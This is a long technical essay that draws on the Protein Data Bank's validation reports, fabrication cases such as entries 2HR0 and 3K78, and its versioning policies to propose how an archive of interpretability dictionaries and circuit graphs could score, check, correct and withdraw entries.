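Smart and colleagues warn that a "clean report" can become an aim in itself. If the software flags a badly fitting loop, the author can delete it. The outliers disappear, and Rfree usually rises only a little. The atomic model is then less complete and no more accurate. A careful reader might notice that the grey part of the coloured bar had grown, but most of the sliders would improve.

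Refinement software can also directly optimize a displayed measure. *Use of knowledge-based restraints in phenix.refine to improve macromolecular refinement* describes two options that push backbone angles towards the allowed regions of the Ramachandran plot, using the same distributions as MolProbity's test. In trials on 19 low-resolution structures, both options improved the Ramachandran scores significantly in every case. Using them is reasonable when the measurements are too blurry to determine the angles, but a good Ramachandran rank then mainly shows that the researcher turned the option on.

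Clashscores may have a similar problem. *CERES* describes a project that re-refined deposited cryo-EM structures with a standard procedure. Typical clashscores rose from 5–10 to 10–25. Some of the original researchers may have set the penalty for clashes too high, which would have made their scores artificially low. The new refinement also left out hydrogen atoms, which may have made the new scores too high.

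A depositor could raise a dictionary's average explanation score by removing the features with the worst explanations, like the crystallographer who deletes a loop. Variance explained would fall only slightly. A depositor could also tune a dictionary to sae-probes, since its datasets are public. An archive could detect such tuning by keeping a few test datasets private. If scores rose every year on the public datasets but stayed flat on the private ones, depositors would be improving little besides the displayed scores.

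The archive could also improve on the wwPDB's before-and-after comparison by running a randomized experiment. For the first few months after introducing a new measure, it could include the score in the preliminary reports of a random half of depositors, then compare the two groups' final submissions.

### Ranking dictionaries against one another

In an invented example, an archive holds 400 dictionaries, and one of them scores 0.78 on sae-probes, which tests how well features recognise properties of a text. It scores at least as high as 300 of the 400, counting itself, so it ranks at the 75th percentile. But among the 40 dictionaries that come from the same language model and layer and have a similar sparsity, 30 score higher, so it ranks at the 25th percentile.

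Both ranks are correct. The tested properties may be easy to recognise at that layer, so nearly every dictionary there does well. The overall rank reflects the choice of layer, and the comparable rank reflects how well the depositor trained the dictionary. The overall rank is also less useful here than in the PDB, where a biologist can often choose between structures of the same protein. A researcher studying one layer of a language model gains nothing from a better dictionary for another layer.

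The comparable rank therefore matters more, but it is also less stable. Suppose another group deposits 20 comparable dictionaries. If all of them are better, the rank falls from 25 to 17, and if all are worse, it rises to 50, even though the original dictionary hasn't changed. If there were already 1,000 comparable entries, the same deposit would leave the rank between 24.5 and 26.5.

The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the dictionary's rank among all the dictionaries that people might train with similar settings, assuming the comparable dictionaries are a random sample of them.

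| Comparable dictionaries | Rank points per dictionary | Range for an observed rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 11 to 47 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 14 to 40 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 20 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 22 to 28 |

Real groups would probably be less reliable than this, because many of the 40 dictionaries might come from a single suite that one team trained with one recipe. Test noise adds to the problem. If the scores of 20 dictionaries differed from the entry's by less than the noise, the test couldn't reliably rank the entry against half its group.

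The PDB can widen the range of resolutions in a comparison group until the group has 1,000 structures. An interpretability archive could widen the range of sparsity and then include neighbouring layers, but it would run out of comparable dictionaries. Neuronpedia probably holds about 3,000 dictionaries at most, so a group of 1,000 would be a third of the site's total. With fewer than about 200 comparable entries, the archive should leave out the slider and plot each comparable score as a dot on a line. Readers could then see how few scores there are and how closely they cluster.

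A rank also can't show whether the whole group is poor. If every dictionary for a layer were nearly worthless, the best one would still rank at the 100th percentile. Each score should therefore appear next to the score of a randomly initialised baseline.

### What the pages could look like

Neuronpedia's feature pages, which show explanations and activating passages, are mainly for exploring. Karvonen and colleagues published interactive charts there that compare hundreds of SAEs on the SAEBench measures, so some of the material for a quality report already exists. But a reader who finds a feature through search would have to know about the charts, find the feature's SAE in them and judge whether its scores were good. For circuit graphs, Neuronpedia displays a completeness score for the nodes a user has selected.

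A dictionary's report could first list the language model, layer, dictionary size and average number of active features, then give a table like this one. The figures are again invented.

| Measure | Score | Random baseline | Rank among 400 | Rank among 40 comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.78 | 0.71 | 75 | 25 |
| Explanation accuracy, from 1,000 features | 0.86 | 0.79 | 62 | 55 |
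| Features that reappear in a second training run | 41% | 0% | Not ranked | Not ranked |

Variance explained and loss recovered would come below the table, without ranks, because training aims directly at a good reconstruction.

The report would then list concerns and unusual features. Missing training settings would be a concern, because the depositor can supply them. A training text the depositor has no right to publish would be an unusual feature.

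A dictionary may have 16,384 features in no meaningful order, so the PDB's coloured strip wouldn't work for it. The archive could instead show marks for problems on each feature's page and next to its name in search results. A feature would get one mark if its explanation predicts its activity badly, another if it doesn't reappear in a second training run, and a third if it responds to a single token although the explanation describes a general concept. As in the PDB, the colours would run from green for no marks to red for three. If the archive tested only 1,000 features, the other 94% would be grey, and readers would need to understand that grey means untested rather than good.

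A mark should prompt a closer look and nothing more, since a feature can be unusual and still be real, like annexin's strained valine.

The report for a graph should put the claim it supports at the top. Here is an invented example.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The answer to this prompt depends on these features |
| Replacement score | 0.58 for the full graph, 0.44 after pruning |
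| Rank of the full graph's score | 64, among 1,200 graphs with the same kind of transcoder and prompts of similar length |
| Switching off the ten most influential features | The answer became less likely for eight, compared with one of ten random features |
| Other transcoders | The same main groups of features appeared in two of three sets |
| Paraphrases | Not tested |
| Role of attention | No expert has reviewed it |

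A group of 1,200 is realistic for graphs, since Neuronpedia's users have made thousands of them. The outline of each node in a graph could show whether switching the node off had the expected effect, had the wrong effect or hasn't been tested. A node should also show any marks from its feature's page. Someone looking at a "Texas" node would then know if the label had failed its test, without opening the dictionary.

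### A single overall score

Many users would still prefer one number. Chen and colleagues added a combined MolProbity score "in response to user demand". The score uses the same scale as resolution, so a structure at 2.3 Å with a score of 1.8 is better than the average structure at its resolution. Shao and colleagues also found they could summarise a structure's quality with three measures (Rfree, local fit and a combined score for geometry) and then reduce those to one.

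The PDB's European centre uses an overall score to order its search results. Smart and colleagues describe it as

overall score = G + X − 30d

where G combines the percentile ranks for geometry, X combines those for Rfree and local fit, and d is the resolution in ångströms. The centre chose the factor of 30 by looking at how it ordered some sets of entries, and Smart and colleagues call it somewhat subjective.

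G and X are harmonic means, which punish a single bad result. For ranks of 90, 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 63, but the harmonic mean is

3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 24.5

An entry with three ranks of 60 has a harmonic mean of 60, so it scores higher than an entry with two excellent ranks and one very low one. This makes it harder for a depositor to hide a serious weakness behind strong scores.

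Even a well-designed overall score can rank the wrong entry first. The archive had 47 entries containing a protein called elongin-B, and the overall score put 5T35 first. But one of the two copies of the protein in 5T35 has a geometric outlier in a region that many researchers study by itself. For that region, a version of the score that Smart and colleagues were still developing ranked 4B9K higher. That entry has no outliers there and has a finer resolution (2.0 Å, compared with 2.7 Å for 5T35).

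An overall score is harder to justify for dictionaries, because the measures often disagree, as they did for Matryoshka SAEs. Whoever chose the weights would largely decide which design ranked first, and depositors would have a single target to optimise.

A search page still has to list its results in some order, and sorting by date or popularity would not reflect quality. The archive could offer a separate order for each common purpose and publish the formula for it. Users who want to recognise a concept in text could sort by sae-probes and explanation accuracy. Those who want to change a language model's behaviour could sort by RAVEL, with dictionaries listed last if they score no better than the random baseline.

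## Finding fabricated and badly wrong entries

The scores in a validation report are calculated on the assumption that the deposited measurements came from an experiment. Thirteen entries, whose structures journals had already published, are no longer in the PDB's current archive because crystallographers or official investigators concluded that the measurements had not come from an experiment. In the two cases that first raised suspicion, outside crystallographers downloaded the files, repeated the calculations and found results that no real crystal could produce.

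### The challenge to entry 2HR0

In 2006 one issue of *Nature* contained three structures of C3b, an immune protein. They came from Piet Gros's group at Utrecht University, the company Genentech, and H. M. Krishna Murthy's group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Murthy's structure, PDB entry 2HR0, differed from the other two in parts crucial to the protein's function. Grant reported in *Crystallographer faked data*, an article for *The Scientist*, that Gros's group soon noticed huge gaps between the layers of molecules in Murthy's crystal. Gros asked Murthy about them and wasn't satisfied with the answers.

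Gros and his student Bert Janssen then brought in Randy Read and Axel Brünger, the inventor of Rfree. Their challenge appeared in *Nature* in August 2007, eight months after they submitted it. They had no diffraction images, but they could download the atomic model and the structure factors, and they found several things wrong:

- Empty slabs 30 to 40 Å thick separated the layers of molecules. Molecules in a crystal hold one another in place, so layers that don't touch couldn't have formed one.
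- The measurements contained no sign of water. Disordered water fills the spaces in a protein crystal and weakens the spots that carry only coarse detail. The spots for 2HR0 looked as if the protein had been in a vacuum.
- The B factors hardly varied. Parts of a protein that stick out into the water usually move more and have higher B factors, but long exposed stretches of 2HR0 were no more blurred than the rest.
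- One part of the protein had unfolded and touched nothing, yet the electron density map showed it sharply.

They also recalculated R with two refinement programs and got values consistent with the published ones. Comparing reported and recalculated R values, as the wwPDB does, would therefore not have exposed the entry. Structure factors calculated from an atomic model are bound to agree with that model.

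Murthy and three colleagues replied that fragments of another protein, probably a contaminant, bridged the gap. They argued that the fragments lay in different orientations in different parts of the crystal, so the map showed them only faintly. They also described a second crystal form without a gap and stood by their data. Gros and his colleagues had written that only the diffraction images could settle the matter.

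The word "fabricated" doesn't appear in the challenge. According to *On making shit up*, a blog post about the case, Read later told a crystallographers' bulletin board that *Nature* hadn't allowed it.

### From the challenge to the last removal

After an investigation, the University of Alabama at Birmingham announced in December 2009 that 11 structures, in 12 PDB entries, were "more likely than not falsified and/or fabricated". Its investigators found no raw data or other experimental records for 2HR0 and held Murthy solely responsible, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retracted papers. Murthy denied any misconduct.

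In April 2018, the US Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct cases in federally funded health research, found that Murthy had "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" falsified or fabricated all 11 structures, which he had reported in nine papers. The finding also covered the structure factors for six of the 12 entries. The government barred him from federal contracts and funding programmes for ten years.

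Murthy had contested the charges before an administrative law judge. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018), he conceded that the structures contained errors, but said they were honest mistakes and that similar errors occur throughout the PDB.

The judge's strongest reason for rejecting this defence was that Murthy's structure factors matched atomic models in which atoms occupied the same place. A careless researcher might build such a clash into a model, but measurements from a real crystal can't confirm a physically impossible arrangement. It also counted against Murthy that the same faults recurred over nearly a decade. When he replaced the files for one entry that had a gap in its crystal, the gap disappeared but the new model contained clashes. The judge concluded that the errors came from fraud or reckless indifference to the truth, and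 that nobody needed to prove how Murthy had made the files.

wwPDB lists the date on which it made each entry obsolete:

| Date | Entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2009 | 1BEF | Journal retracted the paper |
| 9 February 2010 | 1CMW, 1DF9, 2QID | Journals retracted the papers |
| 13 January 2016 | 2HR0 | *Nature* retracted the paper |
| 9 May 2018 | 1G40, 1G44, 1L6L, 1RID, 1Y8E, 2A01, 2OU1 | The Office of Research Integrity asked for removal |

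In December 2009, wwPDB said it would remove the other 11 entries only if journals retracted the papers. *Nature* took six years to retract the 2HR0 paper, so the entry stayed in the current archive for more than eight years after the published challenge. Three of the paper's authors agreed to the retraction, Murthy and one other did not, and one never responded. By the judge's count, other researchers cited Murthy's papers at least 622 times.

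### A birch pollen protein that fitted too well

The other case was found by chance. *Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model* (Rupp, 2012) describes a routine search for a birch pollen protein in PDB_REDO, the collection of automatically re-refined structures. One result was PDB entry 3K78, a structure of the allergen Bet v 1d at 2.8 Å. Its reported R was about 0.27, which is normal at that resolution, but automatic re-refinement had lowered it to 0.126.

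Rupp refined the structure again and reached an R of 0.019. Real data never fit that well at 2.8 Å, because the measurements contain errors and no atomic model captures all the motion and disorder in a crystal. As a control, he ran a similar refinement on 1FM4, a structure of a nearly identical protein.

| | 1FM4 | 3K78 |
|---|---|---|
| R as deposited | 0.197 | 0.273 |
| R after Rupp's refinement | 0.159 | 0.019 |
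| Rfree after Rupp's refinement | 0.213 | 0.040 |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratio of any spot | 36 | 615 |
| Average signal-to-noise ratio at the finest detail | 2.3 | 20 |
| Sign of water in the measurements | Yes | No |

Like the fit, the noise suggested that the data were fabricated. Imperfections in the equipment usually limit the signal-to-noise ratio of even the strongest spots to about 30. In 3K78 the ratio kept rising, roughly as the square root of the spot's intensity. Rupp could closely reproduce the stated uncertainties in a spreadsheet, using a simple formula and random numbers.

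The map for 3K78 also had holes where a real protein has atoms. Crystallographers sometimes mark atoms at the tip of a side chain as absent when they can't see where the atoms are, and 1FM4 had such marks in nine amino acids. In 3K78 the corresponding amino acids also had marks, but these had shifted two places up the list of atoms, so the tips were present while atoms nearer the backbone, and in places a backbone oxygen, were missing. In a real protein those atoms scatter X-rays whether or not the file marks them as absent, yet the map was empty at almost exactly their positions. That makes sense only if someone had calculated the "measurements" from a file with the same atoms missing.

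Rupp considered whether the depositor had innocently uploaded the wrong column, since refinement programs store measured and calculated amplitudes side by side, but the deposited atomic model's R of about 0.27 counts against this. If the amplitudes had been calculated from that model, it would have fitted them almost perfectly from the start, so they evidently came from a different one.

The journal's editors contacted the paper's authors on 9 February 2012, and the PDB made the entry obsolete that month. In *Response to Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model* (2012), the co-authors called Rupp's evidence strong. They wrote that one author had been solely responsible for the structure, and that the paper's main conclusions, about immunology, didn't depend on it. Their university had asked the Austrian Agency for Research Integrity to investigate. The response reports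 that the author responsible for the structure admitted fabricating the data, but a note added before publication says the author later withdrew the admission.

Weiss, Einspahr and colleagues (2012), in *Another case of fraud in structural biology*, wrote that nobody had collected any diffraction images in either this case or Murthy's. They called for a universal system for depositing diffraction images, and for at least one expert crystallographer to referee every paper that reports a crystal structure, even if the structure is a minor part of the paper.

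### Honest errors with similar consequences

Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute made an honest mistake that misled other researchers just as badly. Between 2001 and 2005, the group published structures of two bacterial transport proteins, MsbA and EmrE. In 2006, other groups' work revealed serious errors in them. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* recounts that Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers and the PDB moved the five entries to its obsolete archive. In the first retraction notice, the group explained that one of its own data-processing programs had reversed the sign of certain differences between measurements. The resulting structures were mirror images of the correct ones. The group had used the program for both proteins, so the bug affected every structure.

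Chang's measurements were real, so they could be reanalysed. The wrong structures also fitted the data poorly until the group gave refinement too much freedom. The problem with 3K78, by contrast, was that the fit could become almost perfect.

However, a fit that is too good doesn't prove fabrication. Rupp examined about 40,000 entries for what they implied about the water in their crystals. Both 3K78 and 2HR0 were clear outliers, but so were 1N0Q and 1N0R, whose depositors really had uploaded calculated amplitudes by mistake. They had kept their diffraction images for a decade, so they were able to reprocess them and deposit the correct data.

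Ordinary errors are far more common than fabrication. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* describes errors in experimental structures as very common and often systematic. An archive should therefore look for wrong entries, whatever the reason, and leave questions of intent to employers and funders, who can demand notebooks and interview people.

### Real measurements with the wrong atoms

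Some chemists found an easier way to fake the structures of small molecules, by reusing genuine measurements. *Editorial* (Harrison, Simpson and Weil, 2009) announced that at least 70 structures in *Acta Crystallographica Section E* were false, and that the chemists who published them had acknowledged it. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* (Helliwell and Massera, 2022) explains the method. The chemists took the data for a published compound, replaced an element or group in the atomic model, and reported the result as a new compound. For example, they replaced zinc with copper, cobalt or nickel, or an OH group with fluorine. In the most blatant cases they used the same data for several compounds, according to *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*. In others they made small changes to the data or to the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit.

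The noise in these data was real, so Rupp's test of the uncertainties would not have helped. Ton Spek found the problem while trying out the journal's checking software on back issues. Some distances between metal atoms and their neighbours were unusual, and some structures failed a test based on how atoms vibrate. Two bonded atoms should vibrate by nearly the same amount along their bond. If the atomic model has the wrong element at one position, it has the wrong number of electrons there. Refinement compensates by making that atom look more or less blurred than it is, so its apparent vibration no longer matches its neighbour's.

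Such a test can suggest fabrication without proving it. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations* describes energy calculations on 20 of the false structures. The atoms moved by about 0.5 Å on average, far enough to show that the published versions were wrong. But the people who submitted those structures could have answered that they had only misplaced some hydrogen atoms. It is much harder to explain away identical measurements listed under two different compounds.

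Fabrication has since reached a larger scale. In 2022 a preliminary report alleged that one paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fake papers, had produced nearly 800 papers on invented metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Many of the papers had structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, the main archive for small molecules, and its staff began an investigation. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) treats about 800 of the papers as fabricated and notes that they passed peer review at several major publishers.

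### Why checks at entry weren't enough

PDB staff flagged clashes and other problems in Murthy's deposits more than once and invited corrections, but the HHS Departmental Appeals Board found that he went ahead without making them. The judge called this an "honor system". The archive had no power to refuse a bad structure, and a list of clashes looks much the same whether the depositor was dishonest or careless.

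Half of Murthy's entries also had no structure factors, as *Black sheep among the flock of protein structures* (2010) points out, although journals and funders required them. Without those measurements, critics couldn't look for signs of water and had to rely on the atomic model. *B-factor plots*, a web page that compares Murthy's entries with trusted ones, shows an abnormal pattern in nine of his files, deposited from 1998 to 2007, and anyone could have drawn the same plots years earlier.

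The PDB did publish the files, so people who had a reason to check an entry could do so. Gros's group had solved the same protein and wanted to know why the structures differed. Rupp wanted a structure of a pollen protein and had access to a collection that already included a re-refined version. An interpretability archive should likewise recompute every entry's scores, publish them next to the depositor's, and release the files behind them. Most visitors will ignore the comparison, but the few who need a particular dictionary may notice that something is wrong.

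### What could go wrong in interpretability

Nobody knows how often people fabricate dictionaries or graphs. Neuronpedia checks only the format of uploaded graphs, so a fabricated one could be on the site now, and a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that fabrication is rare.

Fabricating results about an open-weight language model is much riskier than fabrication was for Murthy, because anyone can rerun the experiment. A dictionary of invented numbers would reconstruct almost none of the model's activations. A dictionary that reconstructs them well is useful even if its training record is false, and the false record would matter mainly to people comparing training methods.

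An archive should worry more about small exaggerations and unnoticed mistakes. For each of these, there is a recomputation that would usually expose it.

| Problem | How it could happen | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples | The depositor shows only passages that suit the explanation | Running the feature on the archive's own text and sampling weak activations as well as strong ones |
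| Inflated explanation score | The depositor uses easy passages, or tries several judges and reports the best result | Scoring again with the archive's passages and judge |
| Wrong version of the language model | The record names the base model, but the depositor used the chat model | Comparing hashes, then measuring the fit on both versions |
| Code bug | Faulty software produces the activations | Computing them again with independently written software |
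| Edited graph | Someone deletes error nodes or changes edges | Rebuilding the graph from the prompt |
| Invented intervention result | Someone makes up the probabilities | Repeating the intervention |
| Copied dictionary | Someone alters another group's weights slightly and renames them | Comparing its features with those in every other entry |

Hand-picked examples are probably the easiest way to mislead people. Suppose a depositor describes a feature as detecting deception and shows 20 convincing passages. The archive then runs the feature on text from its own collection, finds 2,000 tokens where the feature is active and samples 100 of them. If only 12 relate to deception, the explanation is wrong, even though the depositor's passages were all genuine.

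An entry that names the wrong version of a language model can be hard to spot, because a dictionary trained on one version may work fairly well on another. A fit score of 0.71 on the named version might look like an ordinary mediocre result, but if the same dictionary scores 0.84 on the chat version, the depositor almost certainly trained it on that version and mislabelled it.

To catch a bug in a depositor's software, an archive needs to repeat the analysis with different software. Rerunning Chang's program would have produced the same wrong structures and appeared to confirm them. An archive could compare results across programs for a sample of its entries, as interp-engine's developers did.

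Copying a dictionary is the closest equivalent to swapping zinc for copper. Reordering the features wouldn't hide the copy, since software can match each feature with its nearest counterpart. A little noise wouldn't hide it either, because adding random noise a tenth as long as each feature's direction leaves a cosine similarity with the original of 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995. Paulo and Belrose's comparisons showed that dictionaries from independent training runs are far less similar than that. A close match can have an innocent explanation, such as further training of an existing dictionary, but the record should then name the original.

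### Results that look too good

A depositor might present a slightly altered copy of a dictionary as a second training run, to show that the features are stable. Agreement of 98% would be suspicious, since independent runs agree much less. Comparing the dead features could show whether the runs were independent. Dead features never activate, so training changes them little, and in two independent runs they should point in unrelated directions. If they match as well, the second dictionary is probably a copy, or the depositor used the same seed twice by mistake. A forger could easily overlook this detail, like the holes in the map of 3K78.

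Too little variation between runs can be another sign of a fabricated or badly wrong entry. If a depositor reports that five runs of a noisy probing test with different seeds agree to three decimal places, the archive should ask for the logs, which may show simply that the seed never changed.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurements on a closed model, so a company could deposit activations it had calculated from the dictionary, much as someone calculated the structure factors for 3K78 from an atomic model. The dictionary would then explain nearly all the variance in the activations, which even good dictionaries don't normally do. If the company altered the dictionary afterwards so that it explained less, further training on the deposited activations would bring the error close to zero, as Rupp's refinement did. With real activations, a substantial error would remain however long the training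 continued.

A careful forger could add realistic errors. Rupp similarly warned that someone who knows what normal noise looks like can imitate it to get past his own noise test. Publishing a test therefore makes it less effective, and the only dependable check on a closed model is to let an outside group run it.

Any automatic search will also produce false alarms. Murthy put the size of the PDB at 132,000 structures. A test that wrongly flagged one honest entry in 1,000 would have flagged about 132 of them, along with at most 12 of Murthy's. The archive should treat a flag as a question to the depositor and keep it private until the depositor has had time to answer. Training logs and a few copies of the dictionary saved partway through training could help answer it, as diffraction images did for 1N0Q. Ten copies of a dictionary with 75 million weights take up only about 3 gigabytes.

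### What recomputation can't catch

An entry can have a correct score and still make a misleading claim. Suppose a feature's explanation is "someone is lying", and the archive confirms that this explanation predicts the feature's activity with 90% accuracy. The depositor claims that the feature reveals when the language model is deceiving its user. But the test measured how the feature responds to passages about lying, which a model can read without deceiving anyone. Repeating the test would give the same score, so a person has to read the claim and check whether the test supports it.

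Recomputation also can't reveal what a depositor left out. Suppose changing irrelevant features appears to confirm a graph 5% of the time. Someone who tries 50 prompts has a 92% chance of finding at least one apparent success, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.92. If they deposit only that graph, the archive can rebuild it and repeat the intervention, and both will match the record. The archive could ask how many prompts the depositor tried, but it couldn't check the answer. It is safer for the archive to test the claim on related prompts it chooses itself, because a lucky result is unlikely to recur on most of them.

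## Correcting, replacing and withdrawing entries

When someone finds an error in an entry, the archive has to decide whether to correct, replace or withdraw it. In the PDB, the decision depends mostly on whether the entry is already public and whether the error is in the atomic model or the measurements.

### Errors found before release

Depositors can change anything in an entry until the wwPDB releases it. If a biocurator finds a serious problem that the depositor can't resolve, such as implausible chemistry, wwPDB's deposition policy is to withdraw the entry when its one-year hold runs out. If a paper describing the structure has already appeared, the archive instead releases the entry with a caveat record, a warning in the file itself. Readers of the paper are better off with flawed files and a warning than with no files. For the same reason, the archive can reverse a recent withdrawal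 if the paper comes out later.

A released entry can be given a new version, replaced or marked obsolete, but it can't be withdrawn. The old files stay available in all three cases.

### New versions under the same identifier

Until October 2017, a depositor who improved a public atomic model received a new identifier, and the old entry became obsolete. The associated paper still cited the old identifier, so the corrected structure was no longer linked to it. According to RCSB PDB's *Revise Your Structure Without Changing the PDB Accession Code*, this discouraged depositors from submitting corrections.

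Depositors can now revise an atomic model and keep the identifier. Each entry starts as version 1-0. A change to the atom positions, the sequence or the chemical description raises the first (major) number, and any other change raises the second (minor) number. Suppose an author corrects a citation (1-1), then corrects a co-author's name (1-2), then rebuilds a misplaced loop (2-0). According to *PDB Entry Versioning* (2019), a page from the archive's Japanese centre, PDBj, the archive keeps every major version but only the latest minor version of each. A reader could download 1-2 and 2-0, but not 1-0 or 1-1. Young notes that the files also list the revisions.

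New measurements, such as better data from another crystal, need a new entry with its own identifier. The depositor can then choose to make the old entry obsolete, in which case anyone who searches for the old identifier on the main websites lands on the new entry. PDBj's *All obsoleted PDB entries* lists these replacements with their dates. For example, 8QLB replaced 7YYX on 2 October 2024, and a month earlier 9GAW replaced two entries.

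### Obsolete entries without a replacement

Occasionally an entry becomes obsolete and nothing takes its place. The current policy allows this in three situations, and the entry must always state the reason:

- A journal retracts the paper, for reasons that also undermine the structure.
- The author asks for it, for example because the structure is wrong, and no paper describes it.
- Someone else, such as the author's employer, asks for it, and either a journal has retracted the paper or an official body has published a formal report.

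The condition about papers in the second case seems to be fairly new. In 2018, wwPDB allowed an author to withdraw an incorrect structure on request, whether or not there was a paper about it. The newer wording probably prevents an author from withdrawing a structure while the paper about it stands.

Under the third rule, the wwPDB doesn't decide whether misconduct occurred. It gives no reason for this, but its staff lack an employer's powers to investigate, and a false accusation could end a career. Waiting for others to decide can delay removal. Seven of Murthy's entries stayed in the current archive for more than eight years after his university announced its findings, although the wwPDB removed them within four weeks of receiving the Office of Research Integrity's formal request.

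An interpretability archive would wait even longer under this rule, because many graphs have no paper to retract and much of the research is done in companies, where no comparable agency investigates. But it has less need to wait, because it can rebuild graphs from open-weight language models itself. If it gets a different result, it can report on the entry's page that it could not reproduce the graph, once the depositor has had time to answer. Such a notice describes the files and does not accuse anyone.

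### Improving other people's structures

Only the original depositor or the wwPDB can create a new version of an entry. Anyone else's re-refined model has to be a separate entry and needs a peer-reviewed paper. The wwPDB considers exceptions case by case for authors who need their entry processed early so they can submit a manuscript.

The main alternative is to publish improved structures somewhere else, as PDB-REDO, the collection where Rupp found the birch pollen entry, does on a large scale. Its software takes an entry's atomic model and structure factors, tries different refinement settings, refines the model again and rebuilds parts of it to fit the electron density better. *The PDB_REDO server for macromolecular structure model optimization* describes a further step for entries with few held-out spots, where Rfree depends too much on which spots are held out. The software divides the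 spots into several groups, holds out each group in turn and compares the results.

Joosten and colleagues tested the method on 16,807 entries and reported in 2009 that it could improve both the fit and the geometry. Later work found better Rfree values, better backbone angles and fewer clashes. Even very recent entries improved, though usually by less than old ones. Players of Foldit, an online puzzle game about protein structures, have also considerably improved some deposited structures, and PDB-REDO can use their results as starting points.

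However, a better score doesn't guarantee a better structure. Re-refinement also improved the fit of 3K78, a fabricated entry. Keeping the original in the PDB is therefore useful, because anyone can compare it with the re-refined version. PDB-REDO lets users download single entries, the whole collection or the software.

An interpretability archive could let anyone deposit an improved dictionary or graph, with or without a paper, as a separate entry linked to the original. The original depositor would keep control of their own entry.

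### Repairing the whole archive

Some errors affect thousands of entries at once. The PDB keeps a shared definition of every small molecule in its structures, including an ideal shape that depositors can use in refinement. If that shape is wrong, the error passes into new structures. wwPDB's *Metalloprotein Remediation* gives the example of F3S, a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms whose stored shape had badly distorted angles. The corrected angles are about 105° at the iron atoms and about 75° at the sulphur atoms.

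The wwPDB planned to repair about 900 definitions of metals and metal-containing molecules and about 13,000 entries, roughly 5% of the archive. Persikova (2025) announced the update ten months ahead in *Coming Soon*, and the wwPDB posted sample files so that software developers could test their programs. The corrected files became available on 24 August 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Remediation of Metal-containing PDB Entries and CCDs* (2026).

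The wwPDB could find the affected entries because every file identifies its small molecules by code. But its policy for archive-wide repairs is to correct descriptions without changing atom positions. A cluster refined against the distorted F3S will probably stay distorted until someone refines the structure again.

The wwPDB has made at least one exception to that policy. It reports that between December 2022 and September 2023 it changed the atom positions in 268 entries whose depositors had used non-standard axes. The correction moved each structure as a whole, so its shape stayed the same. The original positions are still available as the previous major version.

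After reviewing its structure factor files in 2012, the wwPDB updated about 43,800 of them and released the new versions in weekly batches of 1,000 throughout 2013. A researcher who downloaded the archive that summer would have got a mixture of old and new files. Yearly snapshots let researchers repeat a study on exactly the same files. The PDB has kept them since 2005, and the January 2026 snapshot holds 246,905 structures in 1,583 gigabytes, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026).

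### A faulty dictionary behind 200 graphs

Dictionaries play much the same role in circuit graphs as these shared definitions do in structures. Suppose 200 published graphs of Gemma-2-2B use the same transcoder for layer 12, and four papers rely on some of those graphs. The transcoder's makers then discover that their export program set the activation thresholds of 20 features too low, so those features have been switching on when they should have stayed off.

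If the makers of a set of transcoders found an error in it, they could currently upload a corrected file and write a blog post about it. They couldn't warn everyone affected, because Neuronpedia doesn't require graphs to be labelled with the transcoders used to make them. Someone rebuilding an old graph might unknowingly load the corrected file and not understand why the result differed from the published one.

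An archive could do much better if each graph listed the identifier and version of everything it was built from. For a graph of Gemma-2-2B with one transcoder per layer, that means 26 transcoders, the language model and the tracing software. A corrected transcoder would become version 2-0, and the archive could search these dependency links for every graph that used version 1-0.

Most of those graphs may be fine. The software computes each layer's features from the language model's real activations, so a fault in layer 12 can't change which features are active elsewhere. If none of the 20 features was active on a prompt, the correction changes nothing in that graph. Suppose each faulty feature was active on one token in 1,000 and the prompts have 20 tokens. Treating the activations as independent, the chance that a graph contains none of the 20 features is

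0.999^(20 × 20) = 0.67

About 134 of the 200 graphs should therefore be unaffected. The archive can identify them by searching the unpruned files, without running the language model. It then rebuilds the other 66 in under ten minutes, at five seconds each, and repeats their interventions. The split between the last two rows is invented.

| Graphs | What the archive finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
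| 134 | None of the faulty features was active | Notes on the page that the correction makes no difference |
| 52 | The edges change a little, and the interventions still work | Publishes the rebuilt graph as version 2-0 and keeps 1-0 |
| 14 | An important feature disappears, or an intervention fails | Adds a caveat and asks the depositor to reconsider the claim |

If two of the last 14 graphs support a paper, the archive also writes to the paper's authors. They have to decide whether the conclusion still holds, since the archive can tell only that the graphs have changed. The archive should also write new explanations for the 20 features, because the old ones may describe passages that no longer activate them.

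The saving depends on how many features are faulty. With 300 faulty features, the chance that a graph is unaffected falls to about 0.2%, so the archive would have to rebuild nearly all the graphs. Rebuilding them would still be quick for a small language model. For graphs of a closed model, the archive could only add a warning and ask the company to rebuild them.

### When a dictionary needs a new identifier

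A retrained dictionary should get a new identifier even when the data haven't changed, so the PDB's rule about new measurements doesn't transfer well to dictionaries. When a crystallographer refines a structure again, number 50 still refers to the same amino acid, and old references to it still work. But if researchers retrain a dictionary on the same activations from a different random start, feature 14,776 may no longer have anything to do with Texas. A correction that leaves each feature number with its old meaning, like the repaired thresholds, can be a new version under the same identifier.

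The archive should version explanations separately, keep every version, and record which one a graph's author used, because a reader's understanding of a graph can depend on whether a node's label is "Texas" or "Texas law". If the archive followed the PDB's logic, it might treat a new explanation as a minor change and discard the old text. Storage is no obstacle, since 16,384 explanations of 100 characters each take less than two megabytes. Anyone should be able to propose a new explanation, with its score shown next to the old one's.

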